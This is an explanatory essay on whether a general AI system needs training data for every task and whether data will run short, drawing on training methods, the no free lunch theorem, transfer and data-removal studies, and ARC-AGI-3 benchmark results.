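# Does a general AI system need training data for each task, and will data run short?

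## The argument and how current AI systems learn

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from examples. Their developers run a learning procedure over an enormous body of text, then over large sets of demonstrations and exercises. The models learn skills such as translating a letter or finding a bug in a program from this training, without developers writing rules for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) calls such systems general-purpose AI because they can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specific function. Several companies want to go further and build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Forecasters of AGI therefore have to ask whether there will be enough data to train it.

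One well-known argument answers no. Most writers give only parts of it. In full it has five premises:

1. Even a general system becomes good at a task only through exposure to that task or to its close relatives.
2. Each further gain takes a multiple of the data used before.
3. Models need far more data than people do.
4. The stock of human-made data is finite, and developers have already used much of it.
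5. Nothing can replace that data.

The argument's conclusion is that scarce data will limit progress towards general intelligence. "Exposure" here means examples of a task or practice at it, either in training or while the system is in use.

### Why the premises stand or fall separately

Someone could accept that skill requires exposure but deny that data are running out. On that view, progress toward general intelligence is slow and expensive but does not stop. A developer who wants a model to do tax accounting has to obtain and pay for tax accounting data, then do the same for the next profession. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, comes close to this position in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). Patel thinks current models learn very inefficiently and need data made specially for every skill. But he thinks this may not matter much for common office tasks, because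 a developer pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

It is just as coherent to suppose the opposite, that the text is nearly used up but skills carry over well from one task to another. A model could then do a task absent from its training data, and running out of new text would slow improvement overall without preventing models from doing any particular job.

How much the slowdown would hurt depends on the second premise, which concerns how steeply the need for data rises with each improvement. If one step of improvement takes ten times the data, two steps take a hundred times and three take a thousand. While data are plentiful, this only makes improvement more expensive. With a finite stock, it also limits how long improvement can continue, unless the fifth premise is false and developers can manufacture a substitute. Further improvement would then depend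 on how fast they can produce the substitute and how good it is.

The conclusion does not strictly need the comparison with people, since a finite stock of data would run out even if people also needed trillions of words. The comparison also counts against the conclusion, because people show that it is possible to learn from little data. A pessimist who relies on it has to add that nobody will find a comparably efficient method in time.

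Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, avoids that burden. Reed argues that most tasks have never been recorded in a form that a model could train on, so even a very efficient learner would have nothing to learn from. Reed also denies that simulation can fill the gap. These claims amount to the first and fifth premises, but Reed draws a milder conclusion from them. Reed concludes that superintelligence remains possible, but that companies will reach it only by putting their systems to work throughout the economy, where people do these tasks.

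The first premise is also ambiguous, since "system" can mean a trained model or the procedure that trained it. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, relies on this distinction. A neural network trained on chess plays Go badly, but a single learning algorithm, AlphaZero, mastered both games. So even if the premise is true of every trained network, there could still be an algorithm that learns any task from a modest amount of data. Forethought expects data shortages to slow AI progress but not to stop it.

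### How a model learns, stage by stage

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Training adjusts the function's parameters, which are numbers inside it. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 (Kimi, 2026). Patel estimates that the leading closed models have roughly 5 trillion.

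The pieces of text are called tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token is about three quarters of a word in English. Researchers measure training text in tokens because those are the units the model processes.

**Pretraining** comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer feeds in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the procedure compares this forecast with the token that the author in fact wrote. It then shifts the parameters slightly, in the direction that makes the right token more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, writes the quantity to maximise as the sum, over all positions *t* in a passage, of

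log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where P is the probability that the model gives to the actual token x_t in view of the tokens before it. Researchers usually reverse the sign, take the average and call the result the loss. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on it. At nine tenths the loss is 0.11, and at one hundredth it is 4.6.

Pretraining needs no human labels, because the model learns to predict the next word and the text already contains that word. It can therefore use text that people wrote for other purposes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI, reports that its larger model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens, which would be about 25 trillion words if all of it were English. The data includes web pages, computer code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific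 papers, in many languages. DeepSeek's staff filtered out web pages that software had generated in batches or from templates. A year earlier, Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) reported 15.5 trillion tokens for a model with 1 trillion parameters.

The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not reliably do what a user asks. It may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

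**Fine-tuning on demonstrations** teaches the model to answer requests. Each training example pairs a request with a good response, and the model learns to predict the response. These datasets are small compared with those used in pretraining. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, used 9.01 million samples containing 44.5 billion tokens in total, about one for every 740 tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek's larger model. The samples cover chat, science, mathematics, programming and agent work, in which the model acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

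Someone has to produce these demonstrations on purpose. Developers draw on public collections, pay specialists to write responses, and increasingly have other models write them. They also record work in progress. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer Arcee ran multi-step coding tasks in a software tool and kept the whole trace, including every edit, tool call and test result, so that its model would learn from the cycle of editing and testing as well as from the finished program.

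In **reinforcement learning** (RL), the developer supplies a task and a way of scoring the result, the model makes many attempts of its own, and training makes the successful ones more probable. DeepSeek's method compares each attempt's score with the average for all attempts at the same task. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets one point for each of two right answers. The average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below, and training adjusts the parameters to favor the successes. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

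That last case is why demonstrations come before practice. A model has to succeed sometimes before practice can improve it. Patel describes RL as "a kind of synthetic data generation", in which the developer uses computing power to find good attempts and then trains the model on them. People or other models build the tasks and the scoring, while the model in training writes the attempts itself. Scoring is easy when a program can check the answer. For tasks without a clear-cut answer, Arcee's team fell back on a reward model, a second model trained to grade responses.

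Developers organise this stage by kind of work. The *Rufus-Air* recipe starts with reasoning, followed by coding, following instructions, three kinds of agent work, and finally human preferences about open-ended answers. DeepSeek's team instead trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, with its own demonstrations and RL, and then trained a single model to imitate the specialists.

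**In-context learning** happens after training, when somebody uses the model. A user might paste in ten invoices that a firm has sorted by its own private scheme, and ask the model to sort the eleventh. The user supplies the data in the prompt. The model's parameters don't change, so it can't draw on those invoices in a new conversation unless the user includes them again. The amount of data a user can supply is limited by the context window, which is the amount of text a model can work with in one request. For both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 it is one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words. Researchers use a different term, continual learning, for lasting improvement from experience in use. At present developers mostly keep a released model current by fine-tuning it again or connecting it to outside databases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

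### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data" can mean three different shortages. Forethought separates them, with credit to the AI researcher Herbie Bradley:

- **Quantity** is more of what a developer already has, such as further articles of the kind found in Wikipedia.
- **Quality** is better demonstrations of skills that the data already teach, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems.
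- **Coverage** is data on knowledge or skills that the collection lacks. Forethought's example is a record of an expert building a financial model in Excel, for a developer whose existing data show only the finished spreadsheets.

The premise about exposure is a claim about coverage, while the premise about a finite stock usually concerns the quantity of data, particularly text. For example, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* examines whether the supply of human-written text could become the main bottleneck. The two premises are easy to confuse. Ten trillion more tokens of ordinary web text would ease a shortage of text but would not fill the gap in the Excel data.

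### An early version of the worry

Donald Hobson set out much of the argument in *A Data limited future*, a short post of 6 August 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI. Hobson guessed that in the near future deep learning would be able to do anything for which there was enough data, but that the data would be hard to get. Language models would improve only a little more, because they already used most of the good text. Self-driving cars would arrive after a company built a town in a desert and let a thousand of them crash there for months. A robot would learn to make omelettes, given a wholesale supply of eggs and a team to clean up after it.

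According to this argument, AI systems can't make breakthroughs in AI research because there are too few examples of people making them. A model trained on code writes code much like what exists. Hobson thought this situation could plausibly last more than a decade, until somebody found a far more data-efficient algorithm or got a language model to write the code for a superintelligence.

Logan Zoellner, who replied first, made five objections. The first was that people learn from much less data than Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind had presented that year. This is also the argument's third premise, but Zoellner used it against the conclusion. The second was that developers had barely used other media, and YouTube alone was more than a hundred times larger than the text. The third was that self-play, in which a program practises against itself, gives unlimited data. The fourth was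 that regularisation, a family of techniques that keep a model from merely memorising its examples, makes scarcity matter less. The fifth was that where developers had exhausted the data, models were already slightly better than people.

The pseudonymous commenter tailcalled qualified the point about self-play, saying that it works for things a system can efficiently simulate or practise. Hobson agreed that self-play makes AI "crazy good at go" but doubted that it would work for designing a fusion reactor. A human engineer uses a simulation to find out what is true and corrects its errors, whereas a training procedure that rewards high scores will favour designs that exploit those errors. Zoellner then asked about the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. Hobson counted 240 questions, at 12 a year over 20 years, and called that far too few to train a network on, though material from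 elsewhere in mathematics might make up the difference.

Hobson conceded a good deal, saying that AIXI, a theoretical ideal learner with unlimited computing power, would become "vastly superhuman" from Wikipedia alone. On this view, the limit came more from the neural networks of the day than from the data. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, thought the remaining obstacle was producing useful data, and suggested that models should learn from their own careful, many-step reasoning about what people had written as well as from the writing itself.

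## What "general" means: having many skills or being able to learn any skill

People call a system general for two reasons. It may already have many skills, like a language model that can translate, write code and summarise contracts. Or it may be able to learn whatever skill someone needs, as a good new employee does. Having many skills does not imply being able to learn new ones. A model trained on ten thousand tasks may fail at the next one, while a newborn child can do almost nothing but will learn a great deal. The premise that a system needs exposure to each task is close to a truism if the system is general only in having many skills, because it acquired each skill through training. The premise is a much stronger claim if the system can learn new skills.

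Both meanings of "general" are old. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) contrasts two definitions of AI. Marvin Minsky defined it in 1968 as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy's definition, as later paraphrased, was about machines doing tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

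A developer could try to reach AGI by training a system on each valuable task until it covers most of them, in which case the amount of data needed grows with the number of tasks. Another route is to build a system that works out new tasks from what it has learned elsewhere, with little or no training on them. Companies do some of each. Pretraining on trillions of tokens of mixed text is meant to produce broad ability, while RL on separate collections of coding, mathematics and agent tasks is closer to training task by task.

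### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet sides with McCarthy. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill across some range of tasks, allowing for the knowledge it starts with (its priors), the experience it gets and the difficulty of generalising from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar amounts of practice on tasks they did not know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

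He gives the difficulty of generalising a formula:

difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

S is the shortest program that does well enough in the final test, and T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations. H(S) is the length of the shortest program that produces S from scratch, and H(S | T) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given T. If S takes 1,000 bits from scratch but only 200 bits given T, the difficulty is 200/1,000, or 0.2. The difficulty is zero if the behaviour that worked in training also works in the test.

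This accounting is needed because a developer can produce skill at a task by supplying enough data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores situations from a video game with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by using the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, the table could play any video game well. He also gives a real example, OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the game Dota 2 and beat top players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players below champion level found strategies that reliably beat it. Chollet concluded in 2019 that deep learning systems generalised only to new examples of tasks that their training had covered densely, though he allowed that later methods might do better.

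Not everyone accepts this definition of intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but agrees that efficient learning is a sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, finds that a definition based on performance can be so loose that existing systems easily meet it, while one based on learning efficiency can end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle, the class in Chollet's ARC tests. The argument about data doesn't require settling what "intelligence" means, but it does need to specify which property it is about, because a shortage of task data hurts a system far more if it needs a lot of data for every task.

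### The no free lunch theorem

People sometimes cite a mathematical result as proof that every problem needs its own specially built learner. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared algorithms by their error on cases outside the training data. Loosely, he showed that for any two algorithms, each does better than the other on equally many possible problems. For yes-or-no questions, if every possible problem is equally likely, every algorithm has an expected error of exactly one half on unseen cases, the same as guessing.

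This example is adapted from Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021). A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Two learners have tried the same five kinds, and none was tasty. Each of the remaining three is either tasty or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways they could turn out. One learner follows the pattern and predicts that none of the three will be tasty, while the other, a contrarian, predicts that all three will be.

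| Truth about the three untried kinds | Number of ways | Errors by the pattern-follower | Errors by the contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None tasty | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| One tasty | 3 | 1 each | 2 each |
| Two tasty | 3 | 2 each | 1 each |
| All tasty | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 12 |

Each learner makes 24 predictions over the eight possibilities and gets 12 wrong. Any other set of predictions would also be wrong 12 times, because each guess is wrong in half of the possibilities.

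The argument counts the eight possibilities as equally likely, which assumes that the five bowls already tried carry no information about the other three. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, describe this as an assumption that learning is impossible. If the pattern instead has an even chance of holding, and the other seven outcomes share the remaining half equally, the pattern-follower's expected error falls to 29% and the contrarian's rises to 71%. Wolpert himself stressed in 1996 that he was not calling all algorithms equivalent in practice.

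A weaker result holds without the assumption of equal likelihood. Any algorithm that learns from data alone will do badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore favours some patterns over others, which researchers call its inductive bias, and it succeeds where that bias matches the patterns that actually occur.

One bias may suit most of the problems that people care about. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that real data mostly have simple structure and that neural networks tend towards simple patterns. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Almost all conceivable data are noise with no short description. At most one bit string in 512 has a description at least ten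 bits shorter than itself, but real datasets compress by far more than ten bits.

To test the idea, researchers took tables of data on subjects such as online clicks and flight delays, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and used the pictures to train a type of network designed for photographs. It performed well, although the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing. The researchers also found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as the sequences grew more complex. Even untrained networks with random parameters produced simple sequences more often than chance would.

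This is good evidence that one learner can handle many kinds of problems, though not all. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, does a limited amount of computation for each input and fails at some simple problems with recursive structure. People also do badly on some problems. Chollet reports that they are good at finding the shortest route through a modest number of points but do worse than a very crude rule at finding the longest. They also cannot handle shape-packing puzzles in four dimensions.

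So the theorem only slightly supports the premise about exposure. It rules out a learner that does well on every conceivable task. A learner needs information about a task, but that information can come from its design or from earlier training on other tasks, as well as from data on the task itself. The theorem doesn't establish how much task data a learner needs, let alone that it needs a lot in every field.

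### Trained networks and learning algorithms

In his formal scheme, Chollet distinguishes between a learning system and the program it produces, which he calls a "frozen version" of the system's abilities at one task. Tom Davidson makes much the same distinction in his Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, where he argues that learning algorithms transfer between fields far better than trained networks do.

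His first example is AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. It starts with only the rules and an untrained network. As it plays, training shifts the network towards the moves and positions that lead to wins. Only this procedure carries over from chess to Go, and training starts again with a new network. Chess took only four hours, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), from the AI news site Transformer. AlphaZero is an example of an algorithm that works in several fields, but it does not learn from little data. It needed no human games, but it did need an enormous amount of practice in those four hours.

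Davidson gives other similar examples. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control if it is trained on the relevant data. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. A physicist cannot easily become a doctor, but both acquire their skills through the same capacity for learning.

He expects AI companies to do better than evolution, which did not select for learning that worked beyond the savanna. A company could develop an algorithm on coding and mathematics, try it on World of Warcraft, accounting software and government IT systems, and keep revising it until it worked on all of them. If an algorithm can learn tasks that different, he argues, it will very probably be able to learn physical work too.

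Strictly speaking, a record of success in some fields proves nothing about the next field without an assumption that connects them. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, illustrates this with two scientists who have the same favourite algorithms. One tests them on held-out data and uses the best, while the other uses the worst. Averaged over all conceivable problems, neither scientist does better than the other. But this objection applies to every inference from experience, and Wolpert admits that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer to use the worst algorithm.

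A more useful question is how closely the tested fields resemble the untested one. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a developer could choose among 100 million models using only 20,000 test examples and, with more than 99% probability, the chosen model's measured error would differ from its true error by less than 3.4 percentage points. But this guarantee holds only for new examples of the same kind. No such calculation exists for whether a system that does well with accounting software would also do well in nursing.

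Davidson's examples are also all ones that worked. Human learning looks universal partly because people have built universities and workplaces around things that people can learn, though that range is the one that matters to a company that wants AI to do human jobs. Transformer offers self-driving cars as a counterexample, from a case study by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Developers used self-play similar to AlphaZero's, but progress has taken decades instead of hours because safety and practical constraints slow each round of learning. An algorithm can suit a new field and still learn slowly there if mistakes are dangerous and practice has to happen in real time.

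### Bouchard's case against frozen skills

The distinction between having skills and being able to learn them can also support the pessimists. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) argues that general intelligence is, or at least requires, the ability to learn quickly from little data. On this view, a model whose skills don't change after training lacks general intelligence, however many skills it has.

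Bouchard's example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years, and reached Grandmaster, the top league. Bouchard compares this with an imagined professional who has played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, or about 23 years in all. Even with this greatly exaggerated estimate of human play, AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. The 23 years cover practically all of the player's waking life, so they include any time spent learning outside the game.

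Bouchard cares just as much about what happens after training. The Grandmaster league has only about 1,000 players worldwide, and some top players suspect that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because they played it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. AlphaStar could not learn from those games. Bouchard thinks the machine has the advantage in a five-game match, but the human has it over a hundred games in a month. Saying that a person can play StarCraft implies, among other things, that they will adapt when an opponent tries something new. By that standard, AlphaStar had less of the skill than its ranking suggests.

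This argument is persuasive about AlphaStar but harder to apply to language models. Their parameters are also fixed during use, but a user can describe a new tactic in the prompt and the model can act on it for the rest of the conversation. Developers also release new versions every few months, which is too slow to keep up with new tactics in a StarCraft league but may be fast enough to keep up with changes in tax law.

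A commenter on Bouchard's post observed that the same kinds of technique now learn language, code, Go and facts about proteins, so the techniques seem more general than many of the systems they produce. Bouchard replied that language models are "just another narrow AI". They were partly addressing different questions, since Bouchard was judging trained systems and the commenter was judging training methods. Davidson would agree with the commenter about the methods, but he agrees with Bouchard that today's algorithms learn inefficiently. He and Bouchard disagree about how soon a person or an AI system will find better ones.

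### A new employee and an unknown game

An educated adult on her first day as a claims handler at an insurance firm cannot do the job yet, because she doesn't know the software, the firm's rules or whom to ask. But she will probably learn enough to be useful within a few weeks. She easily counts as general if the word means being able to learn the skill, but not if it means already having it.

However, she has had perhaps fifteen years of schooling. She can already read a policy, work out a percentage and write a polite letter, and Chollet's measure would count all of that as prior knowledge and experience. If it also counts as exposure to something closely related to claims handling, the premise about exposure stands, but only because almost anything can count as related. Otherwise, a few weeks of exposure are enough for a learner with the right background.

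Suppose somebody invents a board game and pastes the rules into a model's prompt. The game has to be new because, for Chollet, a real test of generality uses tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. If the model plays sensible moves at once, it does so without any examples of the game, though its training text included many other games. If it starts badly but improves by the tenth game, it is learning in context.

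Forethought treats in-context learning as an in-between case. The network's parameters don't change, but it could still run a learning algorithm and hold what it learns in its temporary internal state. Davidson thinks the parameters of today's models mostly store particular skills rather than a learning algorithm. He thinks in-context learning is already far more flexible than training from scratch and needs far less data, but he expects a strong version to require models that reason in internal numerical states as well as in words.

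If AlphaZero had the rules of the new game as a program, it could play itself until it played well, and the skill would stay in its parameters. The language model doesn't retain what it learned about the game after the conversation ends, whereas the claims handler still remembers her first day of work on her second.

### A weak and a strong reading of the premise

The premise about exposure can therefore mean two things. The weaker reading is that a system needs some exposure to a task, or to something like it, at some point, which might be only a few worked examples or a week of practice on the job. This is hard to dispute, and it fits the no free lunch theorem. But it doesn't imply a general shortage of data, because any firm that can train a new employee could give a machine that much exposure.

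On a strong reading, a system must be trained on large amounts of data for each task before anyone can use it for that task. Dwarkesh Patel holds a similar view. Transformer quotes his suspicion that models will require "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" (step-by-step records of people doing the work) for each field and skill they are to master.

The usual argument from scarce data needs the strong reading. Reed's version needs only the weak reading, because Reed thinks that for many tasks no data exist. Transformer gives the example of running a company successfully for decades. Even a learner that needs only a little data cannot learn a task for which there is none.

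Evidence that training on some tasks does little for others, or that models need many more examples than an apprentice does, would support the strong reading. The fact that even the most gifted people have to practise supports only the weak one.

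## How far training on some tasks carries over to others

Researchers call it transfer when training on some tasks makes a model better at others. If the strong reading is right, and a model needs plenty of data on each task, then training it on programming and mathematics should barely help it with a third task. If training does transfer, the model should start out better at the third task and need fewer examples to learn it.

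Transfer is hard to measure in large language models because few people outside the companies that build them know what the models were trained on. Researchers can count how often something appears in a training set and compare the count with the model's performance. They can also remove material from the training set and see what a model trained on the rest does worse, or test a model on newly invented tasks that could not have been in its training data.

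### Counting examples in the training data

Models that connect images with text can often recognise a kind of bird or aircraft that nobody specifically trained them to identify. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how this ability varies with a concept's frequency in the training data. They counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in the images and captions of five training sets, and tested 34 models. Performance rose with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so each equal improvement required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for test images that closely resembled training images.

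*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' performance on tasks that are equally hard in principle but not equally common in text. One example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Internet users have long used a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, while most other shifts are rare. OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded the shift of 13 better than the rare ones, although the procedure is the same. Its accuracy also depended on the message, at 51% when the hidden message was a likely string of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

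These results are old for this field. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But o1 still did better, and needed less reasoning, when the task was common or the answer was likely. A model that can work through a procedure step by step apparently depends less on training with many examples of that exact version.

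Counts like these can mislead, because common concepts may also be simple, or people may tend to photograph or explain them clearly. The paired ciphers deal with that problem fairly well. But a slope relating performance to frequency does not show how a model would do with none of the material, which is the case the strong reading is about.

### Taking material out

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, in October 2026, it published a comparison of training with and without security material. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model became better at finding and exploiting security flaws as training went on. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the later training data and to security tasks in the RL training. Because it planned to let anybody download the model, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

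Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, describes a test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run any code an attacker chose. A version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

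With all the data, the new model scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. Without the security material, it scored 47.7 points higher, which is five-sixths of the full gain. But removing that material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, so the specialised data did matter for reaching the highest scores.

This is a lot of transfer from general training to exploits, but the experiment did not test a model with no previous exposure to the subject. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3. Moonshot did not repeat the pretraining, so both versions were trained on whatever K3's original training text contained about hacking. Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, though the RL exercises included security tasks until Moonshot removed them. Ordinary programming also involves closely related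 skills, since repairing a memory error and exploiting one both require understanding how the program misuses memory.

K3 was already a capable programmer, scoring 55.95% on Moonshot's in-house test of long coding projects, against 61.2% for K3.1 Pro. Yet both Moonshot and outside testers found it poor at exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covers a joint evaluation by the British and American government AI institutes, in which K3 fell well behind the leading American models on offensive tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, puts K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, a separate test from Carnegie Mellon University. Programming skill was evidently not enough to make K3 good at exploits. K3.1 Pro had much more RL, spread over hundreds of fields, which may have taught it to keep going through long tasks with many steps. Alternatively, the filter may have missed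 some of the relevant data.

Removal had a much larger effect in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. The filtered models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, but this worked far less well on them than on models with other safeguards.

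Part of the explanation is that biology contains many facts that nobody can deduce. A model can't work out which strain of a virus a laboratory used in a particular year, however much chemistry it knows or however well it reasons. Writing an exploit depends more on method, and a model can learn much of that method from other programming.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) found a similar division in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They estimated how much each of five million training documents had influenced particular answers from two language models. For factual questions, the influential documents differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. For simple mathematics, the same documents tended to influence answers to many questions of the same type, and they typically showed a method as a formula or code. A developer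 can therefore delete a fact by deleting the few documents that state it, but would have to find everything that teaches a method to delete that method.

The two removal experiments also differed in what the prompt contained. Moonshot's model had the source code, which included the facts it needed, while O'Brien's models had to answer from memory. When the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. This matters for the argument about scarce data because much of what a new employee has to learn is also plain fact, such as a firm's price list or refund rules. A model without those facts needs someone to supply the documents, which is a much smaller requirement than thousands of worked examples.

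### Games without instructions

Tasks that nobody has met before are a more direct test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of computer games built for this purpose. Their design is based on the definition of intelligence as efficient learning proposed by François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied on notions such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity. People can solve all the games, usually within a few minutes.

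Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To compare two games, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If they found one, the games probably had too much in common.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people seeing the game for the first time. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Trying moves at random therefore scores almost nothing, but the system may reason between moves without a time limit.

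Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and controls what it can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a retest of the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it off. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the score on the public games nearly tripled and the model wrote only about a sixth as much text.

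*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema. The harness has the model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves.

ARC Prize tested later models with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives the November scores on the standard harness in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Faisal (2026) also reports the perfect score with the adapted harness in *ARC Prize 2026*.

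| Month in 2026 | Model and set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch, official harness | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness | 7.78% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, official harness, public games | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's settings, public games | 38.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema, public games | 95.35% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema, public games | 99% |
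| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, adapted harness | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2, standard harness | 79% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard harness | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted harness | 100% |

The Schema scores are somewhat inflated. Zeng and colleagues reran the games on which a model had scored below 80, using a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Anyone can also tune a harness on the public games. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on private games, and Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

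### Learning on the spot or practice on similar puzzles

This rise from almost nothing to 100% in eight months could mean that the models worked out unfamiliar games as they played, or that developers had trained them on so many similar games that they had little left to work out.

The July results for GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence of learning during play. On the same public games, the same model scored 13.3%, 38.3% or 95.35% depending on the harness. Its parameters did not change, so extra training cannot explain the difference. The model already had most of what it needed and did badly because it kept losing track of its earlier reasoning. Schema added some human guidance, but it was about how to investigate games in general.

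GPT-6 Astra behaved similarly without Schema. According to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking each game's state.

The process is easier to see in a smaller system. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents*, built a competition entry on an open-source model that ran without internet access on a single graphics card. The agent tested its guesses about a game with short bursts of actions. It saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files it could read later. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, and no parameters changed in response to the test games. For one submission, however, Frieder used parameters that RL had adjusted beforehand.

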